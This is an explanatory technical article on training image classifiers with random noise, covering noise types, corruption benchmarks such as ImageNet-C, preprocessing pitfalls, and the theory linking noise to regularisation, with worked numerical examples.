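# Training image classifiers with random noise: methods, effects on robustness, and limits in identity and document checks

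## Image classifiers, degraded images and what robustness means

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry", or "genuine passport" or "forged passport". Engineers build nearly all classifiers by machine learning, fitting an adjustable function to many labelled example pictures. The pictures a classifier receives in use are often worse than these examples, because cameras produce grain in poor light, lenses miss their focus, and messaging apps compress files until blocks appear. Noise augmentation is one of the oldest and easiest responses. During training, the engineer adds freshly drawn random noise to the example pictures and keeps their labels, so that the function has to work on grainy pictures as well as clean ones.

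Adding random noise to training images takes a line or two of code, but judging whether it works is harder. A classifier can do well on clean pictures, badly on grainy ones, and worse still on pictures that an attacker has altered.

### Fitting a function to pixels

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Each image in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so it is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Mathematicians call such a list a vector and treat it as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, which lets them measure the distance between two images.

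A classifier is a function f that takes the vector x and returns a probability for each class. Inside it sit adjustable numbers, the weights, written together as θ. Training chooses the weights by means of a loss, a penalty for each wrong or hesitant answer. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class: a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3. For n training images x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, training looks for weights that make the average loss small:

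$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The training algorithm works in many small steps, each time calculating how the loss would change with every weight and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

The aim of training an image classifier is generalisation, meaning good performance on images outside the training set. A low loss on the training images is not useful in itself, since their labels are already known. *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, a paper by Koistinen and Holmstrom from the early 1990s, explains the difficulty. The aim is a low expected loss over all the data the network might encounter, but an engineer can compute only the average loss over a sample. A network with many weights and few training examples can overfit, reaching a low average loss on the sample while the expected loss stays high.

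In their own small demonstration, Koistinen and Holmstrom trained a network with 44 weights to separate two classes, using 44 examples of four numbers each. It misclassified 28.1% of new cases on average, compared with 11.6% for the best possible classifier. Training on 440 noisy copies of the same examples reduced the error to 18.9%. With 176 original examples the gain was smaller, from 21.0% to 14.5%. These examples were far simpler than photographs, and the amount of noise was carefully chosen. Koistinen and Holmstrom warned that its magnitude "cannot be selected blindly".

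### Changing the image, keeping the label

Noise augmentation is a form of data augmentation, which also includes mirroring, cropping and rotating the training images. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, describe the basic form of data augmentation as a random rule that turns an image x into a new image x′ without changing the label. They do not count the new images as extra data. For example, a thousand noisy copies of one cat photograph still provide evidence about only one cat.

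The idea of robustness assumes that degrading an image does not change its correct label. *Complexity Induction* (2026) describes this as the normal assumption but deliberately violates it by adding copies of training images labelled with false classes. For testing, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) state explicitly in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that they assume a corrupted image has the same correct label as the clean one.

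Nothing in the training procedure checks whether an altered image still matches its label. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, but it is still labelled 6. With noise the problem is less obvious, and whether the label still fits depends on the task, particularly on how faint the deciding detail is. A lorry is still recognisable in a photograph with moderate noise, but the same noise may hide the slight printing irregularity that shows an identity card is forged. The card is still a forgery, but training then rewards the classifier for answering "forged" without visible evidence.

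Researchers use the word "noise" for both corrupted pixels and wrong labels. If an annotator tags a wolf as a husky, that is label noise, even if the pixels are perfect. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) studied corrupted pixels with correct labels. They trained small networks on greyscale images of digits, clothing and Japanese characters after replacing each pixel, with a set probability, by a random value. Even when 80% of the pixels in the training images were replaced, the networks classified about 70% or more of the clean test images correctly.

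They suggest that, with the heaviest noise, the network compares each test image with the average training image of each class, because the random pixel errors largely cancel out in an average. This works for digits, whose class averages look different. It is unlikely to work where the classes have almost the same average, as genuine and skilfully altered passports presumably do.

Augmentation does not repair label noise, since every noisy copy of a mislabelled picture carries the same wrong label. Zheng and Teng call augmentation an amplifier of uncertainty because it loosens their upper bounds on error. A looser bound is a weaker guarantee, but the error itself may still fall.

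### Average case and worst case

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Suppose it recognises a sharp photograph of a terrier: that is one success towards clean accuracy. Now someone photographs the same terrier at dusk and the sensor adds grain. Success on this second picture counts towards corruption robustness, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define as accuracy averaged over a set of corruptions c:

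$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\,\mathbb{P}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\,\big]$$

The grain has nothing to do with the classifier; it would have been the same for any other. An attacker works differently. With access to the classifier, the attacker can compute which way to nudge each pixel so as to raise the loss, and shift every pixel by an invisible amount until the answer changes from "terrier" to "toaster". Adversarial robustness is the share of images on which no such perturbation δ within a stated size limit ε succeeds:

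$$\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon\big)$$

One bad direction among countless harmless ones is enough to fail this test. (Adversarial training, which fits the classifier to perturbations of this computed kind, aims at it directly.)

The size limit depends on how size is measured, and two measures are common. The ℓ2 size of a perturbation is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single value. Changing all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 and an ℓ2 size of about 0.55. Changing one number by 0.55 gives the same ℓ2 size, but an ℓ∞ size 55 times as large. Random noise has a large ℓ2 size because it changes every value. Ford and colleagues calculate that Gaussian noise with a strength σ of 0.1 typically changes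 a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 size of about 5.54.

An image classifier can withstand much larger random changes than computed ones. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, measured both on ResNet50, a 50-layer network that researchers have long used for comparison. Making it misclassify a typical test image took random Gaussian noise with an ℓ2 size of 39.0. Computed perturbations with an ℓ2 size of only 0.12, about 300 times smaller, cut its accuracy from 75.2% to 41.1%. Computed perturbations with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.001 cut its accuracy to 18.1%. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so it could not record changes as small as 0.001.

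### From noise injection to corruption benchmarks

Noise training is much older than the tests researchers now apply to it. *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning* credits Sietsma and Dow with proposing in 1991 to corrupt a network's inputs with noise, and Zheng and Teng trace augmentation in computer vision to a 1992 paper by Baird. *Using additive noise in back-propagation training* (Holmstrom and Koistinen, 1992) and *Noise injection into inputs in back-propagation learning* (Matsuoka, 1992) analysed the practice mathematically, while *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) already called it "a commonly used heuristic". Christopher Bishop proved in 1995 that weak input noise acts like a penalty on the fitted function, yet two years later *Noise Injection* still described a full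 justification as elusive. In their textbook account, *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs*, Reed and Marks (1999) argued more simply that the network never receives exactly the same input twice, so it cannot memorise the training data. All this work aimed mainly to improve generalisation from small samples. Researchers began to study degraded images in their own right in the 2010s, after the discovery of adversarial examples and studies by Dodge and Karam, among others, of how badly recognition networks coped with blur and noise. Each group chose its own corruptions, which made results hard to compare, until Hendrycks and Dietterich published a common set in 2019.

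### ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C and mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which are held back from training, and wrote programs to apply 15 types of corruption, in four groups, at five severities each. ImageNet-C therefore contains 75 damaged versions of each image.

| Group | Corruptions | Typical causes |
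|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, patterned windows, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Outdoor conditions, ice on the lens, time of day |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting, stretching, enlargement, file compression |

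CIFAR-10-C applies the same 15 corruptions to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. In ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise ranges from σ = 0.08 at the mildest severity to σ = 0.38 at the worst. The severity numbers are only rough guides. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) cautions that equal nominal levels may affect models differently. *SwordBench* (2026) found that Gaussian noise visibly lowered the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions, from severity 3, while shot noise did so only from severity 4.

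Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich did not simply average the error rates. For each corruption they added up a model's error over the five severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(\text{model})}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the mean of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. On Gaussian noise, AlexNet's average error is 88.6% and ResNet50's ratio is 80%, so ResNet50's error is about 71%. ResNet50's mCE over all 15 corruptions is 76.7.

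Dividing by AlexNet's error gives some corruptions more weight than others. AlexNet misclassifies 56.5% of images with altered brightness and 92.3% of those with impulse noise, so a one-point improvement on brightness changes the mCE about 1.6 times as much as the same improvement on impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge that the choice of AlexNet is arbitrary and that any baseline would work. A hypothetical baseline that is always wrong would make the mCE a plain average error. Papers that use different baselines will therefore report different mCEs for the same model.

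A falling mCE can also be misleading, because a model that is more accurate overall will make fewer errors on corrupted images too. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore computed a relative version, which first subtracts each network's error on clean images. With Gaussian noise, AlexNet's accuracy falls 45 points from its clean-image level and ResNet50's falls 47. Over all corruptions, ResNet50's relative score is 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. Years of progress in network design had raised accuracy on both clean and corrupted images but had barely changed the gap between them.

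Rusak and colleagues found that a standard ResNet50, with no special training against corruption, correctly classified 76.1% of clean ImageNet images and 39.2% of the images in ImageNet-C. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was 42.3% when the three noise corruptions were left out, which implies about 27% on the noisy images.

ImageNet-C is still in regular use, but its scores are less informative for the largest models. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports results on it alongside two later sets that add 10 and 12 further corruptions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found pictures with similar noise, blur and compression in LAION-400M, a huge collection of web images. They also showed that scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C had levelled off. A model trained on such data may score well because its training images had the same kinds of damage.

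Noise augmentation raises the same problem on a small scale, because a network trained with Gaussian noise is then tested on that noise and two similar types among the 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's corruptions and ask researchers who do so to state it clearly. Rusak and colleagues put scores from networks trained this way in brackets, alongside accuracy measured without the noise corruptions.

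## How noise is generated and added to training images

Noise augmentation adds three operations to an ordinary training step. The engineer chooses a noise strength σ, and the program then repeats these steps, usually on a batch of images at a time:

1. Load a training image and its label.
2. Divide the stored brightness values, which run from 0 to 255, by 255.
3. For every value in the image, draw a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
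4. Add the random numbers to the image.
5. Clip the result, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.
6. Normalise each colour channel by subtracting its average over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation.
7. Run the classifier and compute the loss against the original label.
8. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss.

Without steps 3 to 5, the procedure is ordinary training. For example, dividing by 255 turns a red value of 204 in a CIFAR-10 image into 0.8. With σ = 0.1, the program might draw +0.12, making the value 0.92. The red channel of CIFAR-10 has an average of 0.4914 and a standard deviation of 0.2023, so the classifier receives (0.92 − 0.4914) / 0.2023 = 2.12, instead of 1.53 without noise. The program draws new noise on each pass, so the next draw might be −0.04.

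Engineers normally add noise only during training. TensorFlow's *tf.keras.layers.GaussianNoise*, a ready-made network layer, adds noise during training and does nothing at prediction time. An engineer who instead adds noise while loading images must leave it out when loading the test images. Randomised smoothing is the exception because it also needs noise at prediction time.

### Pixel scale and normalisation

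The effect of a given noise strength (σ) depends on the pixel scale. On the 0–1 scale, σ = 0.1 produces visible grain, equal to 25.5 brightness steps out of 255. If the image is still on the 0–255 scale, the same σ typically changes a pixel by a tenth of one step, which disappears when the program rounds to whole numbers. Some networks take inputs from −1 to 1, where the same σ is half as strong as on the 0–1 scale.

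*GaussianNoise*, a function in the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, is designed for pixel values from 0 to 1. By default, it uses σ = 0.1 and clips the results to that range. It raises an error for whole-number images, which catches the most common mistake. But a 0–255 image stored as decimals passes this check, and clipping then sets every value above 1 to 1, which destroys most of the image.

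Normalisation changes the scale again. If the engineer normalises first and then adds noise with σ = 0.1, the noise is five times weaker than intended, only about 0.02 on the original scale, because the channel's standard deviation is about 0.2. Clipping to 0–1 after normalisation also seriously damages the image. Normalised red values in CIFAR-10 run from −2.43 to 2.51, so clipping would merge all darker-than-average values into one shade and all values above 0.69 on the original scale into another.

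Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, added noise before normalising the images so that they could state their results in original pixel units. To do this, they made normalisation the first layer of the classifier. They had to reverse the order for comparisons with other groups' networks, which expected preprocessed images, and they warn that the CIFAR-10 figures from one such comparison do not match those in the rest of their paper.

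### What clipping does to strong noise

Clipping changes the noise distribution for all pixels when the noise is strong, but matters only for nearly black or white pixels when it is weak. The figures below follow from the normal distribution for a mid-grey pixel (0.5) and a black pixel (0).

| σ before clipping | Share of mid-grey values that hit 0 or 1 | Standard deviation left at mid-grey | Average result for a black value |
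|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost none | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 5% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 62% | 0.43 | 0.32 |

When noisy pixel values are clipped to the range 0 to 1, a black value can only get brighter and a white one can only get darker, so the noise at those values no longer averages to zero. At σ = 1.0, the average gap between black and white shrinks from 1 to about 0.37, and most mid-grey values become pure black or pure white. The result looks much more like impulse noise than film grain.

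Some researchers do not clip noisy pixel values to the range 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues, for example, normalise images straight after adding noise, so their classifier also receives values below 0 and above 1. Clipping makes little difference at σ = 0.1, but at σ = 1.0 two groups that report the same noise strength may be training on quite different images if only one of them clips.

### Five kinds of noise

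Gaussian noise is the usual choice. In the formulas below, x is the clean value, x′ is the noisy value before clipping, and z is a random draw from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Noise | Formula | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | x′ = x + σz | Electronic noise in a camera sensor, most visible in low light |
| Uniform | x′ = x + u, with u equally likely to fall anywhere from −a to a | Rounding error when a camera turns brightness into fixed steps |
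| Speckle | x′ = x + xσz | Interference between reflected waves in radar, ultrasound and laser images |
| Shot | x′ = k/c, with k a Poisson count whose average is cx | The random arrival of individual particles of light |
| Impulse | x′ = 0 or 1 with probability p/2 each, otherwise x′ = x | Faulty sensor elements and bit errors in transmission |

Researchers also call speckle noise multiplicative because the random part grows with the pixel's brightness. A Poisson count is the number of events, such as photon arrivals, in a fixed period when the events occur independently at a steady average rate. The constant c is the average count at full brightness, so a smaller c means a darker scene and more noise.

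The settings for a worked example can come from YAMLE, a software library with an adapted version of the ImageNet-C code. Its mildest level for large images uses σ = 0.08 for Gaussian noise, σ = 0.15 for speckle, c = 60 for shot noise and p = 0.03 for impulse noise. ImageNet-C has no uniform noise, so a is set here to 0.139, which gives the same standard deviation as the Gaussian noise (a/√3 = 0.08). A value of 0.8 might then change as follows:

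- Gaussian, with a draw of z = 1.2: 0.8 + 0.08 × 1.2 = 0.896.
- Uniform, with a draw of u = −0.05: 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75.
- Speckle, with z = 1.2 again: 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.944.
- Shot: the sensor expects 60 × 0.8 = 48 photons but happens to count 41, so the value becomes 41/60 = 0.683.
- Impulse: the value stays at 0.8 with a probability of 97%, and becomes 0 or 1 with a probability of 1.5% each.

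For a darker pixel, with x = 0.2, Gaussian and uniform noise still have a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard deviation of speckle noise falls from 0.12 to 0.03, and speckle leaves a black pixel unchanged. Shot noise has a standard deviation of √(x/c), which falls from 0.115 to 0.058. This noise is smaller in absolute terms but larger relative to the pixel's brightness, which is why dim photographs look grainy. At the harshest level of shot noise, with c = 3, a pixel can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1 after clipping.

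Hendrycks and Dietterich left speckle noise out of the 15 benchmark corruptions and provided it separately for researchers to tune their methods on. Their impulse noise is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. The program replaces a pixel's red, green and blue values separately, which produces coloured dots instead of the traditional black and white specks that come from replacing all three values together.

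Impulse noise also shifts the average, even without clipping. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, calculate the expected change as p(½ − x). With p = 0.27, the harshest ImageNet-C setting, a value of 0.8 falls by 0.08 on average and a value of 0.2 rises by the same amount, while mid-grey stays put. (They write σ for this probability, so their "σ" for impulse noise is not a standard deviation.)

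There is no obvious way to match strengths across noise types. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, used impulse noise with p = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and chose Gaussian strengths of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 because the damage looked comparable. Matching the size of the pixel changes would give different strengths. For mid-grey pixels, impulse noise with p = 0.1 produces a root-mean-square change of √(0.1 × 0.25) = 0.16, about half the Gaussian strength of 0.3 they paired with it.

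### How far noise moves an image

The ℓ2 size of Gaussian noise follows from adding up squares. Each of the n values in the image changes by a random amount whose square averages σ², so the squared length averages nσ², and the typical length is

$$\|\delta\|_2 \approx \sigma\sqrt{n}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 and √n = 55.4, so noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of 5.54, as Ford and colleagues calculated. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet classifiers, has n = 150,528 and √n = 388, so the same σ gives a length of 38.8. The random noise that Rusak and colleagues needed to fool ResNet50 had about this length, so its σ was about 0.10. These figures ignore clipping, which shortens the noise.

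The length of the noise vector barely varies between draws, with a standard deviation of about 1.3% of the average for CIFAR-10 and about 0.2% for the larger image. Noisy copies of a photograph therefore lie in a thin shell around it, with almost none close to the original. Cohen and colleagues point out that, once σ is moderately high, the set of noisy photographs hardly overlaps the set of clean ones. A classifier trained only on clean photographs may therefore not classify noisy ones correctly.

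Noise with the same σ obscures a high-resolution image less than a low-resolution one, even though the perturbation vector is longer because it covers more pixels. Cohen and colleagues show this with a hummingbird at σ = 0.5, which is easy to recognise at 224 × 224 pixels but not at 56 × 56. Each patch of sky or feather covers more pixels in the larger image, and averaging over neighbouring pixels cancels much of the noise. Averaging every 2 × 2 block halves σ, so an image with twice the width and height can take twice the noise strength and look the same once shrunk. The CIFAR-sized settings in YAMLE are accordingly lower than those for large images, ranging from σ = 0.04 to 0.10.

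If the loading code adds noise to a large photograph and then shrinks it to the classifier's input size, the shrinking removes part of the noise before training starts. The code should add noise after resizing if σ is meant to describe the noise in the classifier's input.

### Fresh noise or a stored dataset

The algorithm above draws new noise each time it loads an image. One can instead save a single noisy copy of the dataset and train on that. Fresh noise gives the model more distinct images to train on, and the gap grows with each pass over the data. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues, for example, trained for 100 passes over 45,000 images. A run of that length would use 4.5 million different noisy images with fresh noise, but only 45,000 with a saved copy.

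Noise that is added once and stored becomes a fixed part of each picture, so a large network can memorise the specks along with the label. Reed and Marks's argument that noise prevents memorisation therefore holds only for noise drawn afresh each time an image is used. Fresh noise also takes no disk space, and generating it takes little computation compared with running the network.

For test sets, it is better to store the noisy images, because everyone can then test their classifiers on the same ones. But the file format can alter the noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so its images with Gaussian noise also have slight compression damage. An engineer who stores noisy training images this way would train the classifier on both corruptions.

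### Patch Gaussian

Noise does not have to cover the whole image. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, confined it to a square patch whose position changes every time. Their method works as follows:

1. Scale the image to 0–1.
2. Choose a patch width W, either fixed or drawn at random up to a maximum.
3. Draw σ uniformly between 0 and a maximum, such as 1.0.
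4. Make a copy of the whole image with Gaussian noise of strength σ, and clip it to 0–1.
5. Pick a random pixel as the centre of the patch, and cut off any part of the patch that falls outside the image.
6. Replace the pixels inside the patch with those from the noisy copy, leaving the rest clean.

With a mask M that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the result is

$$x' = M \odot \mathrm{clip}(x + \sigma z) + (1 - M) \odot x$$

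where ⊙ means multiplying value by value.

Lopes and colleagues used W = 25 for CIFAR-10. A patch centred on the image covers 25 × 25 = 625 of the 1,024 pixels, or 61%. If the centre is 4 pixels from the left edge and 10 from the top, the image edges cut the patch to 17 × 23 = 391 pixels, or 38%. Each image therefore contains both clean detail and noise, in proportions that vary from one training pass to the next.

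They designed the method as a compromise between two existing ones. If the patch is large enough to cover the whole image, the result is ordinary Gaussian noise. If σ is very large, the noise destroys everything inside the patch, which approximates Cutout, a method that paints a random square in the dataset's average colour. A patch wider than the image may still not cover all of it. On a 224-pixel image, even W = 350 leaves a clean strip when the patch's centre lands near an edge.

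### Choices the formula leaves open

After choosing the type of noise, the engineer has to decide how strong it should be, how many images should get it, and when to add it. Rusak and colleagues either kept σ fixed or picked it at random from a set of up to nine values, and they added noise to only half of each batch so that the network kept training on clean images too. They also trained a second network to generate the noise. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues compared nine proportions of noisy images, from none to all.

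Wiemann and colleagues alternated P clean passes through the dataset with L noisy ones. If passes are numbered from zero, pass t is noisy when the remainder of t divided by P + L is at least P. With P = 10 and L = 5, passes 0 to 9 are clean, passes 10 to 14 are noisy, and the cycle starts again at pass 15.

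## What noise does to the training objective

When a program draws fresh noise for every image, it no longer minimises the loss on the original images. It minimises the average loss over all the noisy copies it might draw:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)\Big]$$

Here δ is the noise and 𝔼 is the average over it. Each training step uses only one draw of noise per image, but the draws average out over many steps. For weak noise, the average loss is roughly the clean loss plus a penalty on how sharply the network responds to small pixel changes. In linear regression, this relationship is exact.

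### Linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x. Its usual loss is the squared error (w·x − y)². Noise changes the prediction by w·δ, so the loss on a noisy input is

$$(w\cdot x - y)^2 + 2\,(w\cdot x - y)(w\cdot\delta) + (w\cdot\delta)^2$$

The middle term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero. In the last term, w·δ is a sum of independent random numbers with variances σ²w₁², σ²w₂² and so on, so its square averages σ²‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The result holds for any σ:

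$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[(w\cdot(x+\delta) - y)^2\big] = (w\cdot x - y)^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|^2$$

For linear regression, an engineer could leave out the noise and add σ²‖w‖² to the loss instead. This penalty gives ridge regression, which discourages large weights.

Suppose two pixels always have the same brightness, and the task is to predict that brightness. The weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) predict it equally well on clean images, but ‖w‖² is 1 for the first pair and ½ for the second. With σ = 0.1, noise adds 0.01 to the loss for the first pair and 0.005 for the second. Training therefore favours the second pair, which averages the two pixels and cancels part of the noise.

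### The expansion for any loss

Neural networks rarely allow an exact formula, but a Taylor expansion gives an approximation for weak noise. Writing ℓ(x) for the loss on image x with its label,

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \delta_i\delta_j \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

The second derivatives form a square table, the input Hessian H, which describes how the loss curves as the pixels change. With Gaussian noise, the first-order terms average to zero. So do the products δᵢδⱼ for different pixels, because the draws are independent. Only the squares δᵢ² remain, each with an average of σ²:

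$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell(x+\delta)] \approx \ell(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$$

The trace, tr H, is the sum of the diagonal entries of H. Noise raises the average loss if the loss around an image is shaped like a bowl and lowers it if the loss is shaped like a dome. On an even slope, the rises and falls cancel. The trace term is therefore not always a penalty.

The full average over the noise blurs the loss by mixing each image's value with those of nearby images. Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu (2023), in *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise*, credit Grandvalet and colleagues (1997) with connecting Gaussian noise to the heat kernel, the formula for how heat spreads through a material.

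### Bishop's theorem

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, looked for a true penalty inside the trace term. For a network with one output f, a target t and the loss ½(f − t)², the curvature along pixel i is

$$\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 + (f - t)\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}$$

The first part is never negative, but the second has no lower bound, so adding the whole expression to the loss might let training drive the loss towards minus infinity. Bishop credits Webb with reaching the full expression earlier, and notes that Matsuoka's 1992 analysis mishandled the second-order terms.

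Bishop's argument for dropping the second part has three steps:

1. Without noise, the best possible network outputs the average target for each input, so f − t averages to zero there.
2. Weak noise moves the best network only slightly, by an amount proportional to σ².
3. The second part already carries a factor of σ², so at the new minimum it contributes only about σ⁴, which is negligible.

This leaves

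$$\text{clean loss} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]$$

This kind of penalty, which favours smooth functions over steep ones, is called Tikhonov regularisation. For a linear function, the derivatives are the weights, so the formula reduces to ridge regression.

The theorem requires weak, zero-mean noise that is independent between pixels. It also assumes plentiful data, a network flexible enough to output the average target for every input, and training that reaches the overall minimum. Early in training, or in a network that is too small, the difference between output and target, f − t, need not average to zero.

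Yuan and colleagues recount An's 1996 objection that the equivalence is not exact because noise also adds a term that depends on the remaining errors. They write that earlier studies had not noticed this term, but Bishop had written it down and argued that it vanishes. An's objection still has merit, as an example shows. Suppose the target is a wave, sin(kx), and the inputs are spread evenly along a line. With unlimited data, the best function under noise training is the same wave with its height multiplied by exp(−σ²k²/2). Under Bishop's penalty, the factor is 1/(1 + σ²k²). For σk = 0.5, these factors are 0.88 and 0.80, and for very weak noise the penalty flattens the wave twice as much as the noise does. The dropped term is tiny at the minimum, but it changes quickly enough nearby to move the minimum. Noise and the penalty both smooth the function and flatten rapid waves more than slow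 ones, but by different amounts.

Bishop proposed minimising the penalty directly instead of adding noise, and in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995) he argued that explicit regularisation should be the method of choice for most practical applications. This takes much more computation for modern image classifiers. Computing the full penalty requires the derivative of every output with respect to every pixel value, or 30,720 derivatives for one CIFAR-10 image and about 150 million for one ImageNet image. Adding noise requires only one random number per pixel value.

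### From curvature to input gradients

Classifiers normally use the logarithmic loss from the first section, which researchers call cross-entropy. The network computes a score s for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities q by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. The chain rule then splits the input Hessian in two:

$$H = J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(q) - qq^{\top}\big)J + \sum_c (q_c - y_c)\,\nabla_x^2 s_c$$

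The Jacobian J contains the derivative of every score with respect to every pixel. The label y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first part is the Gauss–Newton term, whose contribution to the trace is never negative. The second part depends on the errors q − y and averages to zero if the predicted probabilities match the true class frequencies. It also vanishes almost everywhere in networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), because their scores are piecewise linear in the pixels.

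With the second part gone, the trace term becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_c q_c\,\big\|\nabla_x \log q_c\big\|^2$$

Noise in training acts as a penalty on the network's input gradients, the rates at which its log-probabilities change with the pixels. A pixel that raises all the class scores equally adds nothing to the penalty, since the probabilities stay the same. The penalty is also close to zero when the network assigns almost all the probability to one class, unless the gradients are very large.

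Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived the Gauss–Newton penalty for noise in every layer except the output. The input-layer part of this penalty corresponds to noise augmentation. For classifiers, they simplified the formula by ignoring products of different classes' derivatives, arguing that these are small in shallow networks. Their plots show that this works less well for the input layer than for later layers. Unlike the full formula, the simplified one also penalises a pixel that raises every class's score equally.

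Camuto and colleagues then tested how much of the effect of noise the penalty captures. In six-layer networks with 256 units per layer, they added noise with variances from 0.1 to 4 to each layer and estimated the average loss from about 1,000 draws. The penalty was larger than everything the formula left out for all 250 random starting points, both on CIFAR-10 and on a set of house prices, and it stayed larger over the first 100 training steps. These tests cover only untrained and barely trained networks, but the team also trained networks on photographs of house numbers with the penalty in place of noise. The test loss of those networks followed nearly the same course as with noise of variance 0.1 (σ ≈ 0.32).

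The same work describes the penalty in terms of frequency. Networks trained to reproduce a sum of sine waves learned less of the high frequencies when training included noise. "Frequency" here means how rapidly the output changes as the input moves, as in the sin(kx) example, rather than fine detail in a picture. However, a network that relies on fine detail may also have a rapidly changing output.

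### A worked example

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier with this loss. It computes one score, w·x + b, and chooses between two classes by the sign of that score. The margin m is the score if the correct class is the positive class, and minus the score otherwise, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The probability of the correct class is q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

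Take ‖w‖ = 2, σ = 0.5 and a margin of 1. Then:

- The probability of the correct class is 0.731, and the clean loss is 0.313.
- The trace of the Hessian is q(1 − q)‖w‖² = 0.1966 × 4 = 0.786.
- The penalty is (0.5²/2) × 0.786 = 0.098.
- The clean loss plus the penalty is 0.412.

The exact average is easy to compute here because only the noise along w affects the score. The margin becomes 1 + σ‖w‖z, or 1 + z, where z is a standard normal draw. Averaging ln(1 + e^−(1+z)) over z numerically gives 0.407, so the noise adds 0.094 to the loss. The formula overstates this increase by about 5%.

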